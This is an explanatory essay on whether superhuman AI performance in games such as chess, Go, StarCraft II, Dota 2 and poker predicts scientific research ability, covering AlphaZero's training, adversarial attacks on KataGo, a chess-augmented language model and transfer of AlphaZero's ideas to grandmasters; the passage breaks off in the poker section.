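# Does superhuman performance in adversarial closed domains predict scientific research ability?

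## What does the question ask, and what would count as an answer?

Researchers have used games to test machine intelligence since the 1940s, when Alan Turing and Claude Shannon worked on chess programs. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind built AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself and then beat a champion program in each. Other programs have beaten leading humans at poker and in simulated air combat.

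AI systems have also begun to solve open research problems. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists recent results that include a proof about how solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow break down, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, and faster matrix multiplication algorithms.

Forecasters have a practical reason to hope that an AI system's win at a game predicts later scientific discoveries. Game results are easy to obtain and have a clear score. Automated research, in which AI systems carry out most of the steps without a human directing each one, is much harder to measure. But the inference has several versions, and they depend on words that people use loosely.

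### Closed domains and adversarial domains

A closed domain is a task with fixed rules, a known set of moves and an unambiguous score. A computer can simulate such a task with little computation, so a program can practise it far more than any human could. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave AlphaZero the rules of chess and almost nothing else. The program could use the rules to work out which positions might follow a move, when a game had ended, and whether to record a loss (−1), a draw (0) or a win (+1). It played 44 million games against itself in nine hours of training.

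An adversarial domain is a task in which success means beating an opponent who adapts. Chess is both closed and adversarial, as are most of the games AI became famous for playing, which is probably why people treat the two properties as one.

Poker is also closed, although it looks messier than chess. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, contrasts chess, where both players see everything, with poker, where a player must infer the hidden cards and cope with the luck of the deal. Each hand has an exact result, but a strong player still loses many hands to luck, so a fair comparison takes a great many of them. A simulated dogfight is closed because its rules are the flight model the programmers wrote, but a real aircraft also has to cope with weather and faulty sensors.

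Olympiad mathematics is closed but not adversarial. Contestants compete for medals, but they can't change each other's problems, and the people who set the problems already have solutions. Theorem proving in a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a formal proof) is closer to research, because the user may not know whether a proof exists. A proof assistant is a verifier, a program or procedure that quickly and reliably checks whether an answer is correct or how good it is. Much of programming can be checked in a similar way. NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* reports an argument that coding is a kind of game, with clear rules, well-defined goals and immediate feedback from tests. This is true only when the tests capture what the user wanted.

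| Domain | Fixed rules? | Cheap score? | Adapting opponent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes: win, draw or loss | Yes |
| Poker | Yes, with hidden cards | Yes, but noisy | Yes |
| Dogfight simulator | Yes, inside the simulator | Yes | Yes |
| Olympiad mathematics | Yes | Fairly cheap: markers grade each solution | No |
| Theorem proving in a proof assistant | Yes | Yes: a machine checks the proof | No |
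| Programming against a set of tests | Yes | Yes, if the tests are good | No |
| Wet-lab biology | No: finding the rules is the job | No: experiments are slow and ambiguous | No |

Wet-lab biology, meaning experiments on physical cells and chemicals, shares none of the three properties with chess. The lack of an opponent could make it easier or harder for a machine. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, counts it as an advantage because, although experiments may be noisy, "the underlying world is not an adversarial agent", whereas people in business, politics and war do try to mislead one another. King also likens science to board games, since both are abstract and a scientific problem has a restricted scope. But an opponent also helps a learner. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which introduced a public arena where AI models play one another, points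 out that a game gets harder as the opponent gets smarter. In self-play, where a system improves by playing copies of itself, the learner therefore always has a well-matched rival, which a biology laboratory does not provide.

Proof and programming are parts of research that can be closed, so success in closed domains might plausibly carry over to them. It is harder to see how the skill that adversarial domains require, outwitting an opponent, would contribute to research.

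### What "superhuman" means

"Superhuman" means reliably better than the best human specialists at a stated task under stated conditions, so a single win is not enough. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces Morris and colleagues' scale, which reserves "superhuman" for systems that outperform 100% of humans. AlphaZero and the chess program Stockfish are at that level. Deep Blue is one level lower, among systems that match at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults, even though it had beaten the reigning chess champion.

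The stated task does not have to be a game. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, counts AlphaFold as superhuman because it predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino-acid sequence more accurately than the most capable scientists. The label applies only to that task, which is one part of science. King makes the same point about predictive models in general, saying that people define the problem, select the training data and set the measure of success.

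In games with an opponent, the usual measure of strength is the Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two players gives the expected result of a game. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, the expected score for A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, was rated 2804 in December 2026, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Against a player rated 2604, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Since 10 to that power is about 0.316, his expected score is 1 divided by 1.316, or 0.76. The conversion table in the rating regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, gives the same figure. Carlsen would average 0.76 if, for example, he won 60, drew 32 and lost 8 of a hundred games. His nearest rivals, Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura, are 12 points behind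 him, and his expected score against either is 0.52.

An Elo rating is meaningful only within the pool of players it was calculated from. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another. The lists cover different variants of chess and different sets of programs, and Stockfish ranks second on the list where its rating is higher. Subtracting Carlsen's rating of 2804 from either figure would not give a meaningful gap.

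Research has no rating pool of this sort. Laboratories do not play matches against each other, and a discovery in one often helps another. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) acknowledges that the meaning of "superhuman" is not always clear outside zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Its definition relies on human experts to judge whether a system's strategy is below average. A claim of superhuman research would also need expert judges, who would be slower than a scoreboard and more likely to disagree.

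### What research consists of

Research ability is the capacity to choose a problem, form hypotheses, test them, judge the results and produce knowledge that was not known before. In a little more detail, a researcher has to:

1. choose a problem that is open, worth solving and within reach;
2. form a hypothesis or conjecture;
3. work out what would follow if it were true, and design a test;
4. carry out the test, which may be an experiment, a computation or an attempted proof;
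5. interpret the result and revise the hypothesis;
6. judge whether the outcome is correct, new and important.

King describes a robot called Adam that carried out steps 2 to 5 to study the functions of yeast genes. It represented competing hypotheses in logical form, selected experiments that would discriminate between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robotics, interpreted the data and updated the probability it assigned to each hypothesis. People still did an essential part of the research, which was choosing to work on yeast genes and judging that the answers were worth having.

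Surveys of automated research usually divide the work into the steps that lead to a publication. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (2025) has six stages, from literature review to finished paper. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) has eight, including peer review and making posters and slides. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, runs experiments, writes a manuscript and then reviews it. These divisions are useful for building a pipeline, but they can mislead when used to judge research ability, because a system may complete every stage and still produce a paper with nothing new in it. King warns against confusing the production of academic papers with scientific insight.

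King also proposes six levels of autonomy, from 0 to 5, and the upper levels help to show how much of the work a system did. A level 3 system selects and runs experiments, but people have fixed the question and the permitted actions. A level 4 system formulates subsidiary questions within a broad field that people chose. Only a level 5 system identifies important problems for itself. King separates autonomy from the quality of the output, so a level 3 system may make an important discovery and a level 5 system may produce rubbish. A famous result therefore does not establish research ability in the full sense, because people may have chosen the problem or recognised the answer.

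### Three claims that people run together

"Skill at games predicts research ability" can mean that a system that plays games well could also do research, that the technique used to train it could produce a system that does research, or that skill at games is a sign that AI systems will later be able to do research. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

The system claim is that a system with superhuman skill at a game can itself do research. A direct test is to give the system an open problem, without further training, and see whether specialists accept its output as new and correct. One clear success would confirm the claim for that system, provided a similar system without the game skill could not do the same. The claim fails if the system cannot take in the problem or express an answer, or if its answers are worthless. A weaker version of the claim is that what a system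 learned from the game helps it on other tasks after further training, which researchers call transfer. A fair test compares two copies of the same model, only one of which has been trained on the game.

The method claim is that the technique that produced the player may also produce discoveries if it is applied to a research problem instead of a game. This was an early hope for AlphaZero. Julian Schrittwieser, its lead engineer, spoke in Scientific American's *“Superhuman” AI Triumphs Playing the Toughest Board Games* of applying the algorithm to interactions between molecules and to the steps of a mathematical proof. Confirmation would require a result that specialists did not already have and evidence that the technique was responsible, such as a simpler search with the same computing power failing to find it. Repeated failure outside games would count against the claim, and so would simpler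 methods that did equally well. Someone also has to choose the problem and define its moves and score before the technique can start. If people did that, a success supports the method claim only for the middle steps of research.

AlphaZero shows how the method claim can hold while the system claim fails, if shogi stands in for the research problem. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm for chess and shogi, with almost identical settings, but trained a separate network for each game. The chess network chooses among 4,672 possible moves and the shogi network among 11,259, including moves that return a captured piece to the board, which chess does not allow. The superhuman chess network can't play shogi because it has no output for many of the moves. Yet the same method, starting again from random play, overtook the world-champion shogi program in less than two hours.

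The signal claim is that game skill forecasts research ability. It could be true even if no game player ever did research and no game-training method ever led to a discovery, just as a falling barometer forecasts a storm without causing it. The claim can mean that the better players among models at any given date are also the better researchers, or that a rise in game skill comes before a rise in research ability.

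Google makes a version of the claim for its arena, calling games "a robust signal" of general problem-solving and comparing the thinking they require to that required in science. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* had already argued in 2011 that games could test general intelligence, but it proposed sampling many games from a large space of possible ones. That is a much stronger test than mastery of a single famous game, because engineers can build a system specialized for that game.

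The signal claim could hold only among general-purpose systems, where the same model can both play the game and attempt the research. If specialized systems are included, the strongest players do no research at all. Google acknowledged at the arena's launch in 2025 that two such systems, Stockfish and AlphaZero, would beat every leading general-purpose model at chess.

Even there, a correlation would be only weak evidence for the signal claim. Larger and better-trained models tend to improve at many things together, and statisticians can summarise this as a general capability factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the shared variation in models' benchmark scores. If game scores track research ability only because both track that factor, a forecaster who already has a measure of general capability learns nothing more from the games. The evidence would be good if game scores improved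 predictions of research results after allowing for general capability, or if they rose well before the research results did. The claim would fail if game scores added no predictive value after that allowance, or if research ability rose first.

Human experience is a poor guide to whether a machine that excels at a game can also do science. People may expect a brilliant chess player to make a good scientist because they assume that a person uses the same mental abilities for both. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* observes that many superhuman systems appear to use algorithms that differ substantially from human ones, so a machine can play a game at the highest level without the abilities that such play would suggest in a person.

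## What does a superhuman game player learn, and does it carry over?

AlphaZero combines a neural network that judges positions with a tree search that looks ahead through possible sequences of moves. Training changes only the network, so anything AlphaZero has learned about chess must be stored there.

### How AlphaZero learns

The network takes a board position and produces two outputs. The first is a set of probabilities, one for each move, which guide the search towards promising moves. The second is a value v between −1 and 1, which estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. At the start of training, the network's settings are random, so neither output is useful.

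Before each move, AlphaZero runs many simulations in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation begins at the current position and follows moves through already explored positions until it reaches a new one. The network evaluates the new position, and the program adds the result to a running average for every move on the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.

At each step the search needs a rule for choosing which move to follow. Silver and colleagues describe theirs in words: prefer moves with a high average value, a high probability from the network and few visits so far. The usual formula, which researchers call PUCT, adds an exploration bonus to the value:

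score(a) = Q(a) + k × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the simulations that went through move a, and P(a) is the probability the network assigns to a. N(a) is the number of visits to a, N is the number of visits to all moves from the position, and k is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

Suppose a position has two legal moves, A and B. The network gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, and k is 1.5. After 36 simulations, A has 31 visits and an average value of 0.20, while B has 5 visits and an average of 0.10. Since √36 is 6, the scores are:

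A: 0.20 + 1.5 × 0.7 × 6/32 = 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40

B: 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.3 × 6/6 = 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55

The next simulation therefore tries B, even though A has the higher value and the higher probability, because B's five visits are not much evidence. Suppose the simulation reaches a position worth 0.7 to the player choosing the move. B's average rises to 0.20. The extra visit shrinks its bonus slightly, but its score is now 0.59, so the search tries B again. If the position had been worth −0.8 instead, B's score would have dropped to 0.34 and the search would have gone back to A.

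When the simulations run out, AlphaZero chooses its move according to the visit counts. If B kept doing well, 800 simulations might end with 200 visits to A and 600 to B, or shares of 0.25 and 0.75. The network had given A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, but the search looked further ahead and nearly reversed them. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the search's shares. In similar positions later, the network will give B a higher probability from the start, so the search can use its simulations further down the tree.

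The target for the value is simply the result of the game, z (1, 0 or −1). Training adjusts the network to reduce a single quantity, the loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. If the network's value was 0.3 and the player won, this term is 0.7², or 0.49. The second term compares the visit shares π with the network's probabilities p. In the example it is 0.99, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.56 if p matched π exactly. The last term penalises large values of the network's settings θ, which discourages the network from memorising its training games. AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps on each game, with 4,096 positions per step.

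In a hundred chess games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. These counts somewhat overstate AlphaZero's efficiency, since its network needs far more arithmetic for each position than Stockfish did, but the result does suggest that much of AlphaZero's strength came from what the network had learned rather than from the number of positions it searched. During self-play, AlphaZero also arrived at each of the twelve most popular human openings without having seen a human game.

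Later systems relaxed two of AlphaZero's requirements. Its search needs the rules of the game to work out which position follows each move. MuZero, the system in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns a substitute for the rules. It converts what it observes into an internal state, predicts how that state will change after each action, and searches through these predictions. This let it play Atari video games from the screen while remaining superhuman at chess, shogi and Go, though it still needed a great deal of practice and a score. AlphaZero also requires both players to see everything. That isn't the case in poker, where the value of a hand depends on what each player believes about the other's cards. *Student of Games* (2021) describes an algorithm that adds game-theoretic reasoning to search and self-play. It played chess and Go strongly,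 beat the best openly available program at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, and beat the leading program at Scotland Yard, a board game about hunting a hidden fugitive. The paper also proves that the algorithm converges to perfect play given enough computing power and a good enough approximation.

### A new player for every game

These advances made the method more general, but they did little to make any particular trained player more general. An AlphaZero network can play only the game it was trained on. It takes a board encoded as a stack of grids and outputs moves, so it can't receive a question about yeast genes or express an answer. The strict form of the system claim therefore fails for AlphaZero, and no experiment is needed to show this. DeepMind later adapted the method to matrix multiplication in AlphaTensor and formal proof in AlphaProof, but it had to build and train new systems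 to do so.

Some game programs are less specialised than AlphaZero. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), contrasts AlphaZero with general game players. People have to design AlphaZero's input and output layers by hand for each game, whereas a general game player constructs them from a description of the rules. An early example from 1992, Barney Pell's Metagamer, could play a range of chess-like games this way. Scientific American reports a proposal to test whether modern AI systems can master unfamiliar strategy games on the fly.

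A gentler test is to change the game slightly. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argued in a 2026 paper that most celebrated game-playing systems would do badly. According to NYU's summary, systems trained by reinforcement learning become expert at the exact situations they practised, and a change as small as shifting the colours or positions on the screen can make them useless. Planning systems, such as those for chess and Go, are more general because they work out the consequences of moves as they play, but they need a fast and accurate simulation to do so.

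If someone changed a rule of chess, AlphaZero's search could use the new rule at once, provided that programmers supplied it and the network's outputs could still represent the moves. The network's probabilities and values would still come from the old game, however. How well AlphaZero played would depend on how far the search could correct them, and it might need retraining. Retraining takes hours on enough hardware. A researcher who needed millions of practice attempts at each new problem would be in a worse position, unless each attempt took very little time and money.

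Togelius and his colleagues emphasize how much play a program needs to learn a game. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* describes a curiosity-driven program that needed four million keyboard interactions, or about 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game. People usually work out even entirely new mechanics in under ten hours. Togelius and his colleagues propose testing whether a system can win each of the hundred most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without earlier training on any of them, in about the time a person would need. However, Popular Science also mentions that DeepMind's SIMA 2 can play some three-dimensional games it did not train on. SIMA 2 incorporates the language model Gemini, so its breadth may come more from Gemini than from skill acquired in games.

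### The attacks on KataGo

Superhuman players can have weaknesses even in the unaltered game. The best evidence comes from KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

Wang and colleagues trained the attacker much like AlphaZero, except that it always played a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first attack they found induced KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules favoured the attacker. This attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. They then barred KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all of its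 next thousand games.

So Wang and colleagues trained another attacker. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The new attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture. This "cyclic" attacker won 97.3% of a thousand games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting they estimate to be much stronger than the best human players.

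The attacker was not a strong Go player and lost to human amateurs. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap that would almost certainly let a human professional beat anyone.

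KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of the program's self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. This stopped the original attacker, but Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against an improved network, and it began winning again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) systematically studied this defence and two others. The table gives the best-known results, each against an attacker trained to beat the system it faced.

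| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, with practice on cyclic positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such practice | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
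| KataGo, May 2024, with more again | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| A new Go program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

In each round of the nine-round defence, KataGo trained partly against the latest attacker, then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. The final version of KataGo beat the attackers from earlier rounds almost every time, but a new attacker trained with less than 5% as much computing power beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits the same attacker won only 4%, so the training had made KataGo harder to exploit. The 42% in the table came from a different attacker that had trained for longer.

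The last defence tested whether the type of network caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small patches, and its developer suspected that this made it hard to judge whether a large group was safe. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached top human level but was still vulnerable. The researchers now suspect self-play itself. Self-play has the great advantage of always providing an evenly matched opponent, but that opponent shares the program's habits, so the program may rarely reach the positions that would expose its mistakes.

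Scientists have no opponent searching for their blind spots as the attackers searched for KataGo's, so those blind spots might hardly matter, and it is fair to question whether the attacks support any conclusion about research. But anyone who used a learned network to rate candidate molecules or conjectures, and searched for the highest-rated one, would risk a milder version of the same problem, because such a search tends to find the network's errors along with its successes.

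Blind spots also appear when nobody is searching for them. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) tried AlphaZero-style training on Nim, a children's game in which players take turns to remove any number of counters from one of several piles. In the usual version, whoever takes the last counter wins. The complete mathematical solution is to write the pile sizes in binary, one under another, and always leave an even number of 1s in every column. With piles of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), the middle column has a single 1, so the right move is to take two counters from the pile of 3, leaving 1, 4 and 5 (001, 100 and 101).

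A person who knows the rule behind Nim can play perfectly with any number of piles. Zhou and Riis found that self-play ran into fundamental difficulties with the game. Riis, quoted by Queen Mary University of London, describes players that become "competitive while missing optimal moves across many positions". This may be more informative about research ability than the KataGo attacks, because working out the rule is a small piece of mathematics, and a program can get quite good at Nim without doing it.

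### Putting a chess network inside a language model

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model can read a research question. Perhaps a more general system of this kind could use what a chess network has learned if it had access to it. Queen, a model from Princeton University, is an unusually direct attempt to connect a chess network with a language model. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) reports that Queen plays at an estimated rating of 2697, which is close to that of the median grandmaster on the chess site Lichess and almost 500 points above that of the best general-purpose language model tested.

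Queen connects a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that re-implemented AlphaZero, to SmolLM3, a small language model with almost no chess training. The connection is a "bridge" of new layers that lets the language model access Leela's internal representation of the board as it writes.

Training had three stages:

1. The team froze both Leela and SmolLM3, and trained only the bridge and some new symbols for squares and pieces. The model practised answering questions about positions, starting with which pieces stood where and ending with which moves would be legal after a given sequence. On the hardest type it answered 96% correctly.
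2. They trained the model on about 8,400 explanations of chess positions written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At this stage they also adjusted SmolLM3's own settings. The result, which they call PAWN-1, had a rating of 1782.
3. They put the model through seven rounds of improvement modelled on AlphaZero. In each round it proposed three moves in a position and explained the position that followed each one. Another language model merged the three explanations into a single explanation of the original position, and the team trained Queen on the merged version. The chess program Stockfish checked the moves throughout and supplied a better one when all three were mistakes.

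The team's training settings include no learning rate for Leela, so its network apparently stayed as it was from beginning to end.

Bhaskar and colleagues also built a version of PAWN-1 that received a written list of the pieces and their squares in place of Leela's output. They gave it the same practice questions and tested it straight after the second stage. Its rating was 514, which should be compared with PAWN-1's 1782. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) instead compares it with the finished Queen's 2697, and wrongly reports that removing the chess network lowered Queen's rating by 2,183 points. Nobody knows what rating the version without Leela would have reached after seven rounds of improvement, because the team judged those rounds too expensive to repeat.

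Even the smaller gap is hard to interpret, because 514 is probably the lowest score on the scale, given to any model that loses every game. The figure carries an asterisk, and elsewhere in the paper the same starred figure belongs to a model that lost all 32 of its test games. A version that kept Leela but skipped the practice questions also scored 514. The puzzle results are more informative. PAWN-1's first move avoided a serious mistake in 73.9% of tactical puzzles, against 9.7% without Leela and 1.3% without the practice questions. The chess network therefore helped a great deal, but only after the language model had learned to use it.

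The 2697 rating is also approximate. It is based on 32 games against other chess programs, and it fell by about a hundred points in the fifth round before recovering, which may well be noise. It is on the Lichess scale, so it can't be compared with the FIDE ratings of human players. Novaknown reports a rating of 2987 for the Leela network alone, so putting the network's knowledge into words lowered the rating by about 290 points.

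Bhaskar and colleagues considered whether Queen merely copies Leela's move and invents a reason afterwards. They collected a thousand positions that each had at least five moves of nearly equal quality, and Queen chose a different move from Leela in 53.8% of them. This makes pure copying unlikely, but it doesn't show much independent judgement, because the best moves in such positions are nearly interchangeable. Queen's explanations were weaker than its moves. A GPT-5.6 Sol judge scored Queen's use of chess concepts at 2.76 out of 5, compared with 3.61 for Sol's own explanations. Sol may have favoured itself, and no human players took part, but the team also acknowledges that Queen can describe tactical patterns that are not on the board.

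What the chess network had learned helped a different system with a different task, explaining positions in English, but that task was still about chess. Bhaskar and colleagues did not test whether the language model became better at anything else, such as mathematics or planning an experiment. They suggest using the same method in robotics and computer use, where each application would need its own expert network. A game network would then be a useful component for its own game, but this gives no reason to expect a chess network to help in a laboratory.

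### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The strongest evidence that a game-playing system's knowledge can transfer comes from teaching it to people. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find chess ideas that AlphaZero had learned but humans had not, and to teach them to grandmasters.

They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, the long list of numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer. To find one, they took a position and compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search had chosen with lines it had rejected. If z⁺ is the network's activity along the chosen line and z⁻ its activity along a rejected one, they looked for a vector v such that

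v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step of the line. The idea is that v then measures something that the chosen plan has more of. For plans meant to prevent something, they reversed the inequality. Many vectors could satisfy these conditions, so they picked the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero and the concept simple.

Most of the candidates were of no use, because they applied to a single position or were ideas that players already knew. To test whether a concept was teachable, Schut and colleagues first took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's moves in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and checked whether it then did better on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then tested for novelty by checking whether they could reconstruct the concept more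 accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Four grandmasters, all rated above 2600, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They worked on a first set unaided, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and then tried a new set based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
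|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but the percentages are based on few puzzles. At each stage, each player saw four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, so the scores are out of 12 or 16. The fourth grandmaster solved one more puzzle than before. As a group, they went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24. No comparison group studied ordinary puzzles in between, and the second set may have been easier. Answers also counted as correct only if they agreed with AlphaZero. Some of the improvement could therefore reflect practice, or a general feel for the sort of move AlphaZero tends to play.

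The individual positions are more persuasive. In one, a grandmaster developed a bishop directly to its natural square. AlphaZero took two moves to reach the same square, which seemed to waste time. It first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked a pawn move from the opponent, and then retreated it. The pawn move weakened the defences around Black's king, and in one line this allowed White to give up the queen and still stand better. The grandmaster, who called the idea clever, had found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four puzzles for that concept and found two in the next four. The teaching failed with another concept. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle later rejected the right move in a related position because it seemed to let the opponent keep an extra pawn.

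Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero finds such plans because it never learned the rules of thumb that players pick up as beginners, such as bringing the king to safety early. The finding supports treating game-playing programs as a source of knowledge, because after centuries of human study, a program that had only played itself contained ideas that some of the world's best players found new and could partly learn. But AlphaZero did not produce that knowledge in a usable form. People decided that its unfamiliar ideas were worth looking for, devised the tests that separated a few dozen promising vectors from thousands of useless ones, and worked out what the resulting positions had in common.

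## What do wins in strategy games and combat simulators show?

Researchers seldom have the complete information that chess and Go players have, and they often commit to a plan long before they know whether it will work. Strategy video games, poker and air combat are closer to research in these respects, so success in them might be better evidence of research ability than success at chess.

### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

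StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, seeing only the map near their own units. DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, had about 10^26 possible actions at each step. According to *AI and Wargaming* (2020), it used no search-based planning, so its network chose each action directly.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe two stages of training. The network first learned to predict human players' actions from recorded games, which placed it above 84% of players. It then improved by playing in a "league" of AI players. Plain self-play works badly in StarCraft because strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program may keep changing strategy without getting better. The league had three main agents, one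 for each of the game's races, which practised against past and present versions of all the league's players. It also had nine "exploiters", trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. These were much like the attackers that researchers later trained against KataGo, but they played during the main agents' training, so the main agents could learn from their defeats. After 44 days the league had produced almost 900 distinct players.

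AlphaStar depended on human examples far more than AlphaZero did. In a smaller experiment, the full method reached an Elo rating of 1540, while a version without human data reached 149, below the game's built-in opponents. Vinyals and colleagues explain that a program exploring at random is very unlikely to find the thousands of precise steps that a new strategy needs before it starts to work.

The final version of AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players on the official server. Rock Paper Shotgun reports that it could not beat the very best players and was in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players in its region, so more than a hundred people could have ranked above it. AlphaStar was therefore not superhuman in the sense used here. It also played anonymously, so opponents had little chance to study it, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how well it would perform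 against someone who played it repeatedly.

An earlier version of AlphaStar had started an argument about fairness by beating two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, five games to none each in December 2018. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) found 14 occasions on which AlphaStar averaged more than 400 actions per minute for five seconds of combat. Professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 in combat, and he could not confirm that any of them had exceeded 450. In one game AlphaStar averaged only 180 actions per minute to Komincz's 270, and its busiest five seconds were slower than his. But Komincz hit his peak early in the game, by switching between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar hit its peak in battle, where every action counted. AlphaStar could also see the whole map at once, apart from the areas hidden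 from any player, while a person has to move a camera around. When DeepMind made a version that used a camera, Komincz beat it, although that version had trained for only half as long.

DeepMind gave the final AlphaStar a camera view and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds (*AlphaStar*, 2019). The game's own counter can record one of these actions as three, so the cap still allowed bursts of almost 800 a minute on that counter. Wünsch, a co-author who helped set the limits, thought the result felt fair. Vinyals and colleagues found that either tightening or loosening the limit made AlphaStar weaker. Loosening it may have hurt because the program then spent its training on fine control of units instead of on varied strategies. Speed was probably not the whole explanation for AlphaStar's success, but we can't tell from its win rate how much was due to planning and how much to speed.

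OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained it for ten months by self-play, with 80% of games against its current version and 20% against older ones. OpenAI rewarded it for winning and for intermediate achievements such as collecting resources. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play it, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Its win rate was still 99% without the 3,140 wins in which people abandoned the game.

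OpenAI Five's results are better evidence of superhuman play than AlphaStar's, although they came from a reduced version of the game. OpenAI Five could handle only 17 of the 117 heroes, and hand-written scripts decided what to buy. Its average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, not much faster than a typical person's 250. However, it received all the available information at every step, while a human player has to click around the map to find it. Berner and colleagues doubt that this advantage mattered much.

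Two of their experiments bear on research more directly. In one, they took a skilled version of the program and trained it further to give more weight to distant rewards. It kept improving up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, so the method can learn to plan over thousands of steps. The other experiment dealt with a changing task. The publisher kept revising the game's rules and the team kept revising the program, so about every two weeks they altered the network in a way that preserved its skill, which saved a great deal of time. But a new network trained for two months on only the final version of the game beat the original in more than 98% of games.

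### Hidden cards and negotiation

Because poker hides the cards, a good player has to bluff at the right frequency. If they never bluffed, their bets would reveal too much about their cards. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100. The opponent must risk $100 to win $200. If one in three of the player's bets is a bluff, calling gains $200 a third of the time and loses $100 the rest, for an average of zero. The opponent then has no good way to exploit the player by calling or folding.

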